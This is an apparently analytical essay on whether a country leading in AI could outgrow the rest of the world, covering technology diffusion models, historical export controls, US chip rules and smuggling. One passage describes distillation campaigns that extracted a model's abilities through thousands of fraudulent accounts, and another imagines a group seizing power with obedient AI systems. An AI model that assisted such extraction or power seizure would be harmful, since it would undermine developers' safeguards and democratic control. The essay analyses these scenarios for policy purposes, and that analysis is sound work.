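Some followers did far better than the average. On Maddison's estimates, Japan's economy grew by more than 9% a year between 1950 and 1973, and its income per person rose from a fifth of the American level to about two thirds. South Korea's income per person rose from less than a tenth of the American level in 1950 to more than two fifths in 1998. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978. It made 32 million tonnes of steel in 1978 and 353 million in 2005, while its output of integrated circuits rose almost 900-fold.

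Foreign technology was only part of the reason for this growth. All three countries also invested a very large share of their output and moved millions of people from farms into factories. But no country at the technological frontier has grown this fast for decades, and the obvious explanation is that frontier countries have nobody to copy.

The three have not overtaken the United States in income per person. Japan reached about four fifths of the American level around 1990 and then fell back. China is at about a third, calculated from the IMF's figures for output and population at purchasing power parity. China's economy is nevertheless larger than the American one on that measure, because China has four times as many people. A follower that never quite catches up in technology can still outproduce the leader, at least while production depends on people.

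### Krugman's model of invention and copying

The standard model of this process comes from Krugman's *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (1979). It has two regions, a North that invents new goods and a South that learns to make them later. The total number of goods grows at the innovation rate, g. Goods that only the North can make pass to the South at the transfer rate, μ. If μ is 10% a year, a new good stays exclusive to the North for ten years on average.

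Let N be the number of goods that only the leader can make, and S the number that the follower can make too. The follower adds μN goods a year, so its range grows at the rate μN/S. When N is large compared with S, there is a lot to copy and the follower gains ground. When N is small, invention outpaces copying. The ratio settles where both ranges grow at the same rate, which means that μN/S equals g, or

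N/S = g/μ.

The table uses invented starting values to show what would happen if AI sped up one rate or both.

| Case | Innovation rate per year | Transfer rate per year | N/S | Share of all goods the follower can make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 67% |
| Both 100 times faster | 500% | 1,000% | 0.5 | 67% |
| Innovation 100 times faster, transfer 10 times | 500% | 100% | 5 | 17% |
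| Innovation 100 times faster, transfer unchanged | 500% | 10% | 50 | 2% |

If both rates rise a hundredfold, the leader stays ahead by the same proportion, but the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present range of goods falls from about eight years to about a month.

In every row, the follower's range of goods eventually grows as fast as the leader's. Steady diffusion therefore leaves the leader ahead by a fixed proportion, and the leader can't outgrow the world unless innovation keeps speeding up relative to transfer. However, the model counts kinds of goods, and a country that can make something may still lack the factories to make much of it.

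The model also gives followers a larger share of goods than the lag formula does. When the transfer rate is 100% a year, a good stays exclusive to the North for a year on average, but the South copies some goods within days. So the South can make a sixth of all goods even though the North's inventions multiply so quickly. If every good took exactly a year to copy, the South could make only one in 148.

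Krugman took the rates of invention and copying as given, while Grossman and Helpman made them depend on profit. In their model, Northern firms invent when they expect to earn enough before being copied, and Southern firms copy when copying is profitable. A larger Northern workforce then raises Northern wages relative to Southern ones, whereas Krugman found that it lowers them. The link between profit and copying matters for the argument about AI because a large number of valuable new products would presumably give followers more reason to spend money on copying.

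### Hoarding ideas

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a single project could win by keeping its discoveries to itself. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have taken over the world. If change came ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

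In Kokotajlo's model, research projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard them. A project can use every public idea plus its own hoard, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. The project with the largest hoard is therefore the fastest, and its lead in ideas keeps growing, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. He expected leaks and spying to speed up only slightly, since people and their institutions would be much the same as before.

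Christiano objected that hoarding ideas is expensive, because a company that keeps its ideas to itself gives up the money others would pay to use them. It then has less to spend on developing new ones, so it falls behind companies that share, both in ideas and in computing power. He added that if a company's ideas really made it so much more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world simply by selling its products.

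Kokotajlo answered that AI companies already ran for years on investors' money. But he accepted that this would be harder in a boom, when the people rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor a few years later. A government could avoid this problem by funding a secret project with a tax on the whole AI economy, because its revenue would grow with that economy. Another participant, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could sell services without revealing how they work, as Google does with search. That protects the method only partly, since competitors can train their own models on the service's answers.

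In early 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew his central argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had noticed the mistake. Suppose the leader has 90 more ideas than its rival and the rival gains 30 a year, so the lead is three years. If AI then makes everyone ten times faster, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to be 900 ideas ahead.

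If nobody shares anything, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. If the leading project gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources, it is like a lead car that gets most of its acceleration from a wind blowing on both cars. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

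Under the lag formula, a project that hoards its discoveries and finds 10% of its new ideas itself ends up with 100 ideas for every 90 that are public. This puts it 0.15 doubling times ahead of a rival with only the public ideas, or about eight weeks if the stock of ideas doubles every year. To have a hundred times as many ideas as that rival, the project would have to find 99% of its ideas itself.

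Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the beginning could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. By the same arithmetic, that company would have only 1.4 times as many ideas as its rival. His view therefore requires either that a few of those ideas matter far more than the rest or that the company's share rises over time. Christiano, whose doubts were about companies, had agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

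### Whether copying would speed up too

In Krugman's model, faster progress helps the leader only if invention speeds up more than copying. Responding to Davidson's essay in 2025, Kokotajlo argued that invention would speed up more. If AI makes one country's progress a hundred times faster, foreign engineers who buy its new product still need months or years to take it apart, understand it and set up a production line, and by then the product is obsolete. He also expected fewer leaks, because once AI systems do the research, hardly any people know the secrets and a human spy can't get a job as one of the researchers.

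Davidson asked why AI would speed up designing something from scratch but not copying it, when the copier also has AI and starts with more clues. He and Kokotajlo turned out to have different followers in mind. Kokotajlo was thinking of a country with human engineers and little else, and Davidson of one with AI nearly as good as the leader's.

Kokotajlo and Davidson then moved closer to agreement. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold if other countries had equally capable AI. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be huge during an intelligence explosion, perhaps equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He found it plausible that a follower using the weaker AI would then be too slow. But he expected the leader's software to stop improving so quickly at some point. Followers would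 then get AI about as good and might still have years to copy the leader's machines.

Davidson also argues that American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad because it would be profitable. AI can do much more with workers, factories and raw materials than without them, and most of the world's are outside the United States. The companies' systems might show German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. The Germans would also learn things they could use elsewhere or pass on. Neither the buyer nor the seller has any reason to worry about the effect on America's share of the world economy.

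Kokotajlo agreed that foreign production would happen but doubted that it would help the host countries much. European colonisers also built factories, mines and railways abroad, and often traded peacefully, but the profits and the power mostly went to Europe. Davidson found the comparison chilling, though he pointed out that the German government could tax whatever American companies made in Germany.

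Davidson's argument is stronger for a follower whose AI is close behind, and Kokotajlo's is stronger for a follower with no advanced AI. A lot therefore depends on the size of the AI gap when growth takes off.

### Lags in models and lags in factories

The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them, currently come from China and are only months behind the best closed American models. A country that can't build a model this good can still run one, such as Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot, if it has enough computers of its own.

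People can start using a new model almost immediately. WIPO found that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, whereas the telegraph and the car took about four decades to spread that far. ChatGPT didn't need a new network because it used the existing internet. But poor countries still make little use of generative AI, and only 12% of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

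Physical technologies still spread slowly. According to WIPO, clean energy technologies have typically needed decades to reach 1% of their market. Nuclear power took 20 years in France, and direct reduced iron, which is made without melting the ore, took about 60. These technologies need expensive plants, supporting infrastructure and official approval. But a follower sometimes adopts a technology faster than the leader did. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to reach 80% of cropland in the United States but five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had a simpler approval process.

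AI might shorten all of this, but a follower would still need existing machines to build its first robot factories. Suppose that robot factories can double their number every year, and that the leader has 1,024 of them when a follower obtains the complete designs and builds its first. The follower is still ten years behind, because it needs ten doublings to reach 1,024. If it could start by converting 256 car plants into robot factories, it would be two years behind. A country with a lot of industry could therefore recover from a late start in AI much more easily than a country with little.

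Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about whether the leader could build up its industry before followers got equally good AI. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's productive capital and is six months ahead, and capital elsewhere doesn't grow in the meantime. If the leader's capital doubles every year, it will have about a third of the world's total after six months. If it doubles every three months, the share will be 57%, and if it doubles every month, 96%. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could pass half in that time. Davidson agrees that it could then outgrow the world, but isn't sure that capital would double every three months so soon after the intelligence explosion.

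## Restricting the spread of technology

A leader that wants more time can try to stop followers from getting its technology. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to do this. Davidson is least sure of this part of the argument.

### What a leader would have to block

Technology leaves a country in several forms, each of which is hard to block in its own way.

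| What the leader must block | How it gets out | What blocking it costs the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products, such as chips and robots | Sales, resale through third countries, smuggling | Export income, and customers who switch to a rival |
| Production equipment, such as lithography machines | Sales, second-hand machines, spare parts and servicing | Export income, and a stronger reason for followers to build their own |
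| Know-how | Papers, patents, product launches, spies | Slower research at home, because scientists learn from one another's publications |
| People | Emigration, jobs abroad, students returning home | Fewer foreign scientists willing to come |
| Model weights (the trained parameters of an AI model) | Hacking, theft by staff, deliberate publication | Security measures that slow the developers' own work |
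| Access to AI services | Subscriptions, rented computers | Much of the income that AI could earn abroad |

Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to stop another country from getting a few chips, phones or robots to take apart. But having one copy of a product doesn't mean a country can make it in quantity. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the example of aircraft engines, where Chinese firms still trail the top producers despite government support, because the research is expensive and the skills take a long time to learn.

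Restrictions on people can easily backfire. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, and then kept him in the country until 1955 so that he couldn't take his knowledge to China. After he was allowed to leave, he led China's missile programme. A similar policy in AI would be damaging, since a large share of the leading AI researchers in the United States come from China.

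### Britain's bans on artisans and machinery

For more than a century, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad. A 1718 law punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and craftsmen abroad who refused to return could lose their property. From 1750 Parliament also banned exports of textile tools and machines, and in the 1780s it extended the ban to equipment for the iron and steel industries.

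Samuel Slater, a former apprentice at an English cotton mill, sailed for New York in 1789, having memorized the designs of its machines. By the end of 1790 he was running a water-powered spinning mill in Rhode Island, about 20 years after Richard Arkwright opened the first such mill, in Derbyshire. William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800, and his family later ran one of the largest engineering works in Europe.

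Parliament let craftsmen leave Britain freely from 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. Textile manufacturers had supported the machinery ban because it held back their foreign competitors, while machine makers complained that it sent orders to French and Belgian firms. The bans may have slowed other countries somewhat, but it is hard to say by how much, because most of them also lacked experienced mechanics and cheap coal.

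### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom lasted until 1994. Its embargo covered many technologies, including advanced computers and chipmaking machines.

Soviet planners responded by copying the IBM System/360. Their first versions appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the original. They also bought technology from companies willing to break export rules. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard under false export papers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the controllers. American officials said the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers.

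The Soviet Union never caught up with the West in computing. CoCom's export controls were probably part of the reason, but central planning was bad at producing new electronics anyway, and no one has convincingly separated the two effects.

The embargo also cost its members sales. In 1987 a panel of the American National Academies estimated in *Balancing the National Interest* that national security export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985, or about 0.2% of GDP. The loss was modest for a rich country, partly because the two blocs had never traded much.

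### The atomic bomb

The United States kept most of its wartime atomic bomb programme secret, and a 1946 law stopped it from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The Soviet design closely followed the American plutonium bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had described to Moscow.

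The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme one or two years. A lack of uranium delayed the programme more than gaps in scientific knowledge did. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's supply of uranium ore, and Soviet scientists could build their first reactor only after they found uranium in defeated Germany.

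This suggests that a leader can delay a rival for longer by withholding scarce materials and equipment than by keeping designs secret. Even a temporary delay can matter. If economies doubled every year, a follower four years behind would have a sixteenth of the leader's output.

### What East Germany gained from spying

The best measurement of what stolen technology is worth comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the records of its foreign intelligence service, which list the information that informants supplied between 1970 and 1989, to see which industries received the most. They compared this with the gap between East and West Germany in each industry's total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined).

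The gap narrowed more in industries that received more stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the spying. A few high-quality pieces of information accounted for most of the benefit.

Twenty years of intensive spying helped East Germany, but it remained far behind. In 1988 the country showed off a prototype one-megabit memory chip but never managed to mass-produce it. Glitz and Meyersson also found that industries close to the West German technological frontier gained the most from stolen information. If that holds for AI, theft would help a follower that is months behind much more than one that is decades behind.

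### The rules on AI chips

Current American policy focuses on computing power. In October 2022 the government began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. It also restricts sales of the most advanced lithography machines and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip.

The policy has changed direction several times since then. In April 2025 the government extended the licence requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. In July it agreed to allow sales again, but by then China wanted its companies to buy fewer H20s. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay 25% of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia,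 its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026.

McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for keeping export controls, and describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

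Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it wasn't allowed to buy, as long as the chips stayed abroad and belonged to a foreign company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that American officials had begun mapping this trade by August, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model drew attention to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, then issued a rule that took effect on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the main changes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

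- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small by the standards of AI companies.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 2027, to get a licence.
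- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, except when the buyer is an American company.
- The rule formally cancels most of a January 2025 regulation that the government had never enforced. That regulation would have created export controls on the weights of some AI models.

The controls therefore restrict chips and production equipment much more tightly than models. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

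### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because most of it goes undetected. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI used indictments and news investigations to count allegedly smuggled chips, which had the combined computing power of nearly 300,000 H100s. It then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators find about a quarter of the total. Its central estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

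Trade records also suggest that smuggling is substantial. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis report that China's figure for servers from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's own. Much of that gap is innocent, because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped, and many of the servers contain no AI chips. But the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which only AI servers cost.

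The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, shows how hard the rules are to enforce. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

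The November rule targets the computing power that Chinese companies rent. It seems to have had an immediate effect. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for data centres there on hold. Nvidia also said it would make smaller cloud companies verify who was using its chips and where (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*). It is too early to know how much computing power Chinese companies will lose.

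### What the controls have done to China's computing power

China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

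Export controls are only one reason for the gap. American AI companies also have much more money to spend. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The controls have a clearer effect on what China can make. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so together they will provide less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia ships. Without the best lithography machines, Huawei's suppliers can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia. Memory is an even tighter constraint for now. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

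Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to be three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the American frontier. Smuggled chips, rented chips, published research and copying help explain why the gap in models is smaller. A chip shortage might matter more after AGI, when a country would need chips to supply much of its labour as well as to train a few models.

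### Whether controls speed up substitution

Critics argue that the controls push China into building its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure for this reason in May 2025, although Nvidia has a financial interest in selling more chips.

Market shares seem to support the argument. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites projections from the investment firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, and that Huawei will have about half. Huawei's output has also grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a report that Huawei made 200,000 of its main AI chip in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025.

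These figures overstate how independent China has become. Huawei's leading chip in 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. A company can also take over a market because its foreign competitor is no longer allowed to sell there, even if customers get fewer and worse chips. And China wanted its own high-technology industries well before 2022. Its "Made in China 2025" plan, which Ding and Dafoe discuss, dates from 2015.

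Still, the controls have given Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which probably speeds up their progress. This may be clearest in memory, where Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's chips will do more with each unit of memory, so Huawei would still be far behind in computing power.

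The controls could therefore help the leader for some years and then stop helping. They would help most if AI began to accelerate growth before about 2030, while China still depended on foreign equipment and memory. If the acceleration came in the 2040s, the controls' main effect might have been to lead China to build a complete chip industry of its own.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower acquire some of an AI model's abilities without obtaining its weights or repeating the research behind those abilities. A developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and a competitor can do it with any model it can use.

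Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a heavy user might have, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

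In September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and recommended countermeasures to American developers. China threatened to retaliate if the United States tried to hold back Chinese models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

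These reports show that distillation is common, but they don't show how much of China's progress depends on it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the published figures. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Distillation is unlikely to account for all of China's progress, since Chinese developers have published training methods of their own, and a distilled model still takes a lot of computing power to train and run.

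Anthropic already bars users in China, but a developer that sells answers to millions of customers can't easily keep all those answers out of competitors' training data. Martindale notes that it may be easy to block a direct attack, but much harder to stop a competitor from buying other customers' conversations. The only complete protection is to keep the best models for internal use, which means giving up the income from selling them. A leading developer might do this during an intelligence explosion, when its newest models would be worth more as researchers than as products.

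### When restriction pays

Blocking sales makes the leader poorer now in the hope of giving it a larger share of the world economy later. Suppose that a restriction costs the leader a fraction c of its output, once, and delays the follower by an extra time T. If economies double every D years, the delay multiplies the leader's lead by 2^(T/D), while the lost output multiplies it by 1 − c. The lead grows overall if

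T > D × log₂(1 / (1 − c)).

The right-hand side is also the time the leader needs to grow back to its former size. So a restriction increases the lead if it delays the follower for longer than the leader takes to recover.

| Doubling time of output | Delay needed if the leader loses 10% of its output | Delay needed if it loses a third |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 4.6 years | 17.5 years |
| 1 year | 8 weeks | 7 months |
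| 3 months | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 1 month | 5 days | 18 days |

At today's growth rates, a country would be foolish to give up a tenth of its output to delay a rival by a year, but if output doubled every three months, the gain would be many times the loss. Davidson similarly argues that a few weeks of slower growth could seem a small sacrifice for economic dominance.

The calculation leaves out the follower's losses, which would make the restriction more attractive to the leader. It also assumes that the leader loses only once. The loss would be much larger if the restriction slowed the leader's growth year after year. Ding and Dafoe warn that export restrictions often make it harder for a country's own innovators to advance faster, because companies with fewer customers have less to spend on research. If American companies stopped selling AI services abroad, Chinese companies could take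 over their customers.

Timing is also a problem, because the restrictions would have to be in place before followers got the technology, and therefore probably before growth became fast enough to make the restrictions cheap.

Restrictions have so far cost the United States very little. SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Even if American companies had lost all of that business, the loss would be about 0.04% of American GDP. A ban on selling AGI services abroad would be far more expensive, because most of the factories and workers that AGI could make more productive are in other countries.

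### Why companies keep selling

A restriction can benefit a country even when each company it binds would gain by selling. Suppose that five companies can each earn $10 billion by selling a technology abroad, and that each company's sales reduce the country's future advantage by $20 billion. The country would be better off if none of them sold. But a company that sells earns $10 billion and bears perhaps a fifth of the damage from its sales, or $4 billion, so it gains overall. A company that held back alone wouldn't achieve much, because the other four would still sell.

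Ding and Dafoe argue that a technology deserves a government's attention as "strategic" when it is important, has large externalities (side effects on others) and affects rival nations differently. In those cases neither companies nor individual branches of the military will protect the national interest on their own.

Nvidia's behaviour fits this description. Grunewald writes that Huang spent years insisting there was no evidence of chip smuggling while lobbying to sell more chips to China. The government hasn't been united either. It tightened the rules in April 2025, loosened them in July and December, and tightened them again in November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the latest rule, which suggests that the Commerce Department was no longer leading the policy.

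### Who could keep it up

Davidson thinks the United States as it is today would not make the effort needed to outgrow everyone else. Its companies would compete to sell, and many Americans would object to making the whole world, including themselves, poorer to dominate other democracies. Davidson considers two other scenarios more likely. The United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries for reasons of security or ideology, or a small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy. China could also lead its own bloc.

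A bloc with a security motive has a precedent in CoCom, which lasted 45 years, through many changes of government, even though its members often disagreed about what to restrict. But CoCom blocked only a limited list of goods, to countries that its members traded little with. A wider embargo on China, one of the world's largest trading nations, would cost far more and depend on allies with different interests.

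Britain's experience suggests another source of support for restrictions, which Davidson leaves out. Companies that use a technology may want the government to keep it from their foreign competitors, as the textile manufacturers did. AI developers are in a similar position today, because they lose little when Nvidia can't sell chips to China and gain if their Chinese competitors have fewer chips. A restriction can therefore last without a highly coordinated government if its costs fall on a few companies and other powerful companies benefit. AI developers wouldn't support a ban on selling AI services in the same way, because they would bear the cost themselves.

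A group that had seized power could order every company to stop selling to other countries without worrying about elections. But it couldn't control the chips and robots already abroad, and it would still need foreign equipment and materials until it could make its own. An obvious attempt to cut off the rest of the world would also give other governments a strong reason to pool their technology.

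Davidson is probably right that a leader would need unusual unity to block everything, but it may not need to block everything. When growth is fast, a partial restriction that delays followers by another year could help the leader more than complete secrecy would have helped Britain or the United States, which both failed to achieve it. This would work only if the followers depended on something scarce that the leader controlled, as China now depends on foreign memory and lithography, and needed more than a year to replace it.

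## Trading blocs and the problem of holding them together

A leader that restricts trade also loses access to what other countries make. The growth equation in the earlier examples leaves this out because it treats each country as a self-contained economy. But a German factory may use Korean memory chips and American software, so growth depends on the size of the whole connected economy.

Forethought uses the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, to illustrate the problem. If it stopped trading with everyone else, the other countries could form a trading bloc with the remaining three quarters. Under the same equation and constant as before, the United States would start at 25, growing by 2.5% a year, while the bloc would start at 75, growing by 7.5%. The bloc's output would become infinite after a little over 13 years, when American output would be only 37.5.

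The result reverses if the other countries don't trade with one another. If they are 15 separate economies with an output of 5 each, each starts out growing by 0.5% a year, and none gets past 6.25 before American output grows without limit. A country with a quarter of world output could therefore outgrow the rest of the world only if the other countries were divided.

### The 50% threshold

Suppose that two blocs with outputs A and B don't trade with each other, and that a bloc with output Y grows at a rate g(Y), which rises with Y. The ratio A/B then grows at the rate

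g(A) − g(B),

which is positive only if A is larger than B. If the two blocs together make up the whole world, A needs more than half of world output.

This derivation assumes that both blocs have the same technology and that goods and ideas move freely inside each. It also treats goods as interchangeable, so a bloc can replace a lost import by making more of something else. And it assumes all the outsiders work together. If they split into rival groups, the leader only has to be larger than the largest group.

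A bloc with a bare majority of world output would take a very long time to gain a decisive advantage. If it starts with 51%, it has to grow about 2,400-fold to reach 99%, compared with 126-fold if it starts with 64%. The 51% bloc could also lose its majority if a single member with 2% of world output left.

A technological edge lowers the share of world output that a leader needs to pull ahead. Suppose that growth rates are proportional to output, and that the leader grows e times as fast as a follower of the same size would. If A is the leader's output and B is the combined output of the rest of the world, the leader pulls ahead when eA > B, or equivalently when its share exceeds 1/(1 + e).

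| Leader's growth compared with an equally large follower | Share of world output it needs |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 1.5 times as fast | 40% |
| 2 times as fast | 33% |
| 3 times as fast | 25% |
| 4 times as fast | 20% |

The leader has to keep this edge until it produces more than half of world output. With a fourfold edge, a country that starts with 25% of world output takes almost nine years to match a bloc that starts with 75%. If the bloc copied the leader's technology after eight years, it would still be 1.5 times the leader's size and would win.

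Control of an essential input also changes the threshold, because it affects how much each side can produce after they stop trading. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output but depends on the others for a key material. If a break cut its output by half and theirs by only a fifth, the leader would be left with 30% of the original world output and the others with 32%, so the leader would lose its majority.

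### Self-sufficiency in chips

Advanced AI chips are the clearest example of this dependence. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan with chemicals and silicon wafers from Japan and lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. ASML buys the mirrors for its best machines from Zeiss in Germany and makes the light sources in San Diego. South Korean companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory.

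A country can't make a chip if it is missing even one essential step. ASML took about two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet lithography from a research project into a machine for mass production, and the United States would have to repeat much of that work if it lost access to the company. AGI would presumably speed up the design, but somebody would still have to build and test the machines.

An alliance could come much closer to self-sufficiency. The countries that Nvidia's chips pass through are all American allies or partners, so an American-led bloc could carry out almost every main step in making them. It would still have to replace Chinese materials, since China refines most of the world's rare earths and gallium. The bloc would also depend heavily on some small members. The Netherlands produces only about 1% of world output, but without it the bloc would lose its only source of the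 most advanced lithography machines.

### Sudden and gradual decoupling

Davidson imagines the United States growing to more than half of world output after AGI and then suddenly ending all foreign trade. He suggests that every country's output might fall to a third of its former level, which would leave the American share unchanged. This assumes that every country loses the same proportion of its output. If the United States started with 60% of world output and fell to a third of that, it would produce 20% of the original total. It would then keep its majority only if the rest of the world's output fell by more than half, from 40% to below 20%.

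Davidson expects fast growth to make the damage brief. But if growth depends on output, a smaller economy also recovers more slowly. Under the hyperbolic equation, an economy that falls to a third of its size needs 2/g years to recover, where g is its continuous growth rate before the fall. At 6% a year, that is 33 years. An economy that had been doubling every year would need about three years, and one doubling every month would need about three months. The equation probably overstates the recovery time, since engineers don't forget what they know when a factory closes, but a leader that broke off trade early in the acceleration could still lose years.

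Davidson finds gradual decoupling more plausible. The leader would build its own version of each essential product before it stopped buying the foreign one, so its growth would slow but its output would never fall. The United States has begun to do this with chips by getting TSMC to build factories in Arizona.

Going slowly has drawbacks too. Other countries can see what the leader is doing and use those years to replace American products. The leader also keeps exporting in the meantime, so its technology continues to spread.

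### What a threat to leave is worth

The better a country would do without trade, the better the terms it can demand for continuing to trade. A leader that could manage alone may therefore not have to leave a bloc to benefit from this. Suppose the leader and everyone else produce 100 between them when they trade, but the leader would produce only 45 and the others 15 if trade stopped. Trade then adds 40, and if the two sides split this equally, the leader gets 65 and the others 35. If each side could produce 30 alone, splitting the gains equally would give them 50 each.

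Trade on these terms makes the leader richer, taking it from 45 to 65, but cuts its share of the total from 75% to 65%. To keep its 75% share, it would have to take three quarters of the gains from trade. The others might accept even that, because they would have 25 rather than 15. Refusing would leave them poorer and would not stop the leader from outgrowing them.

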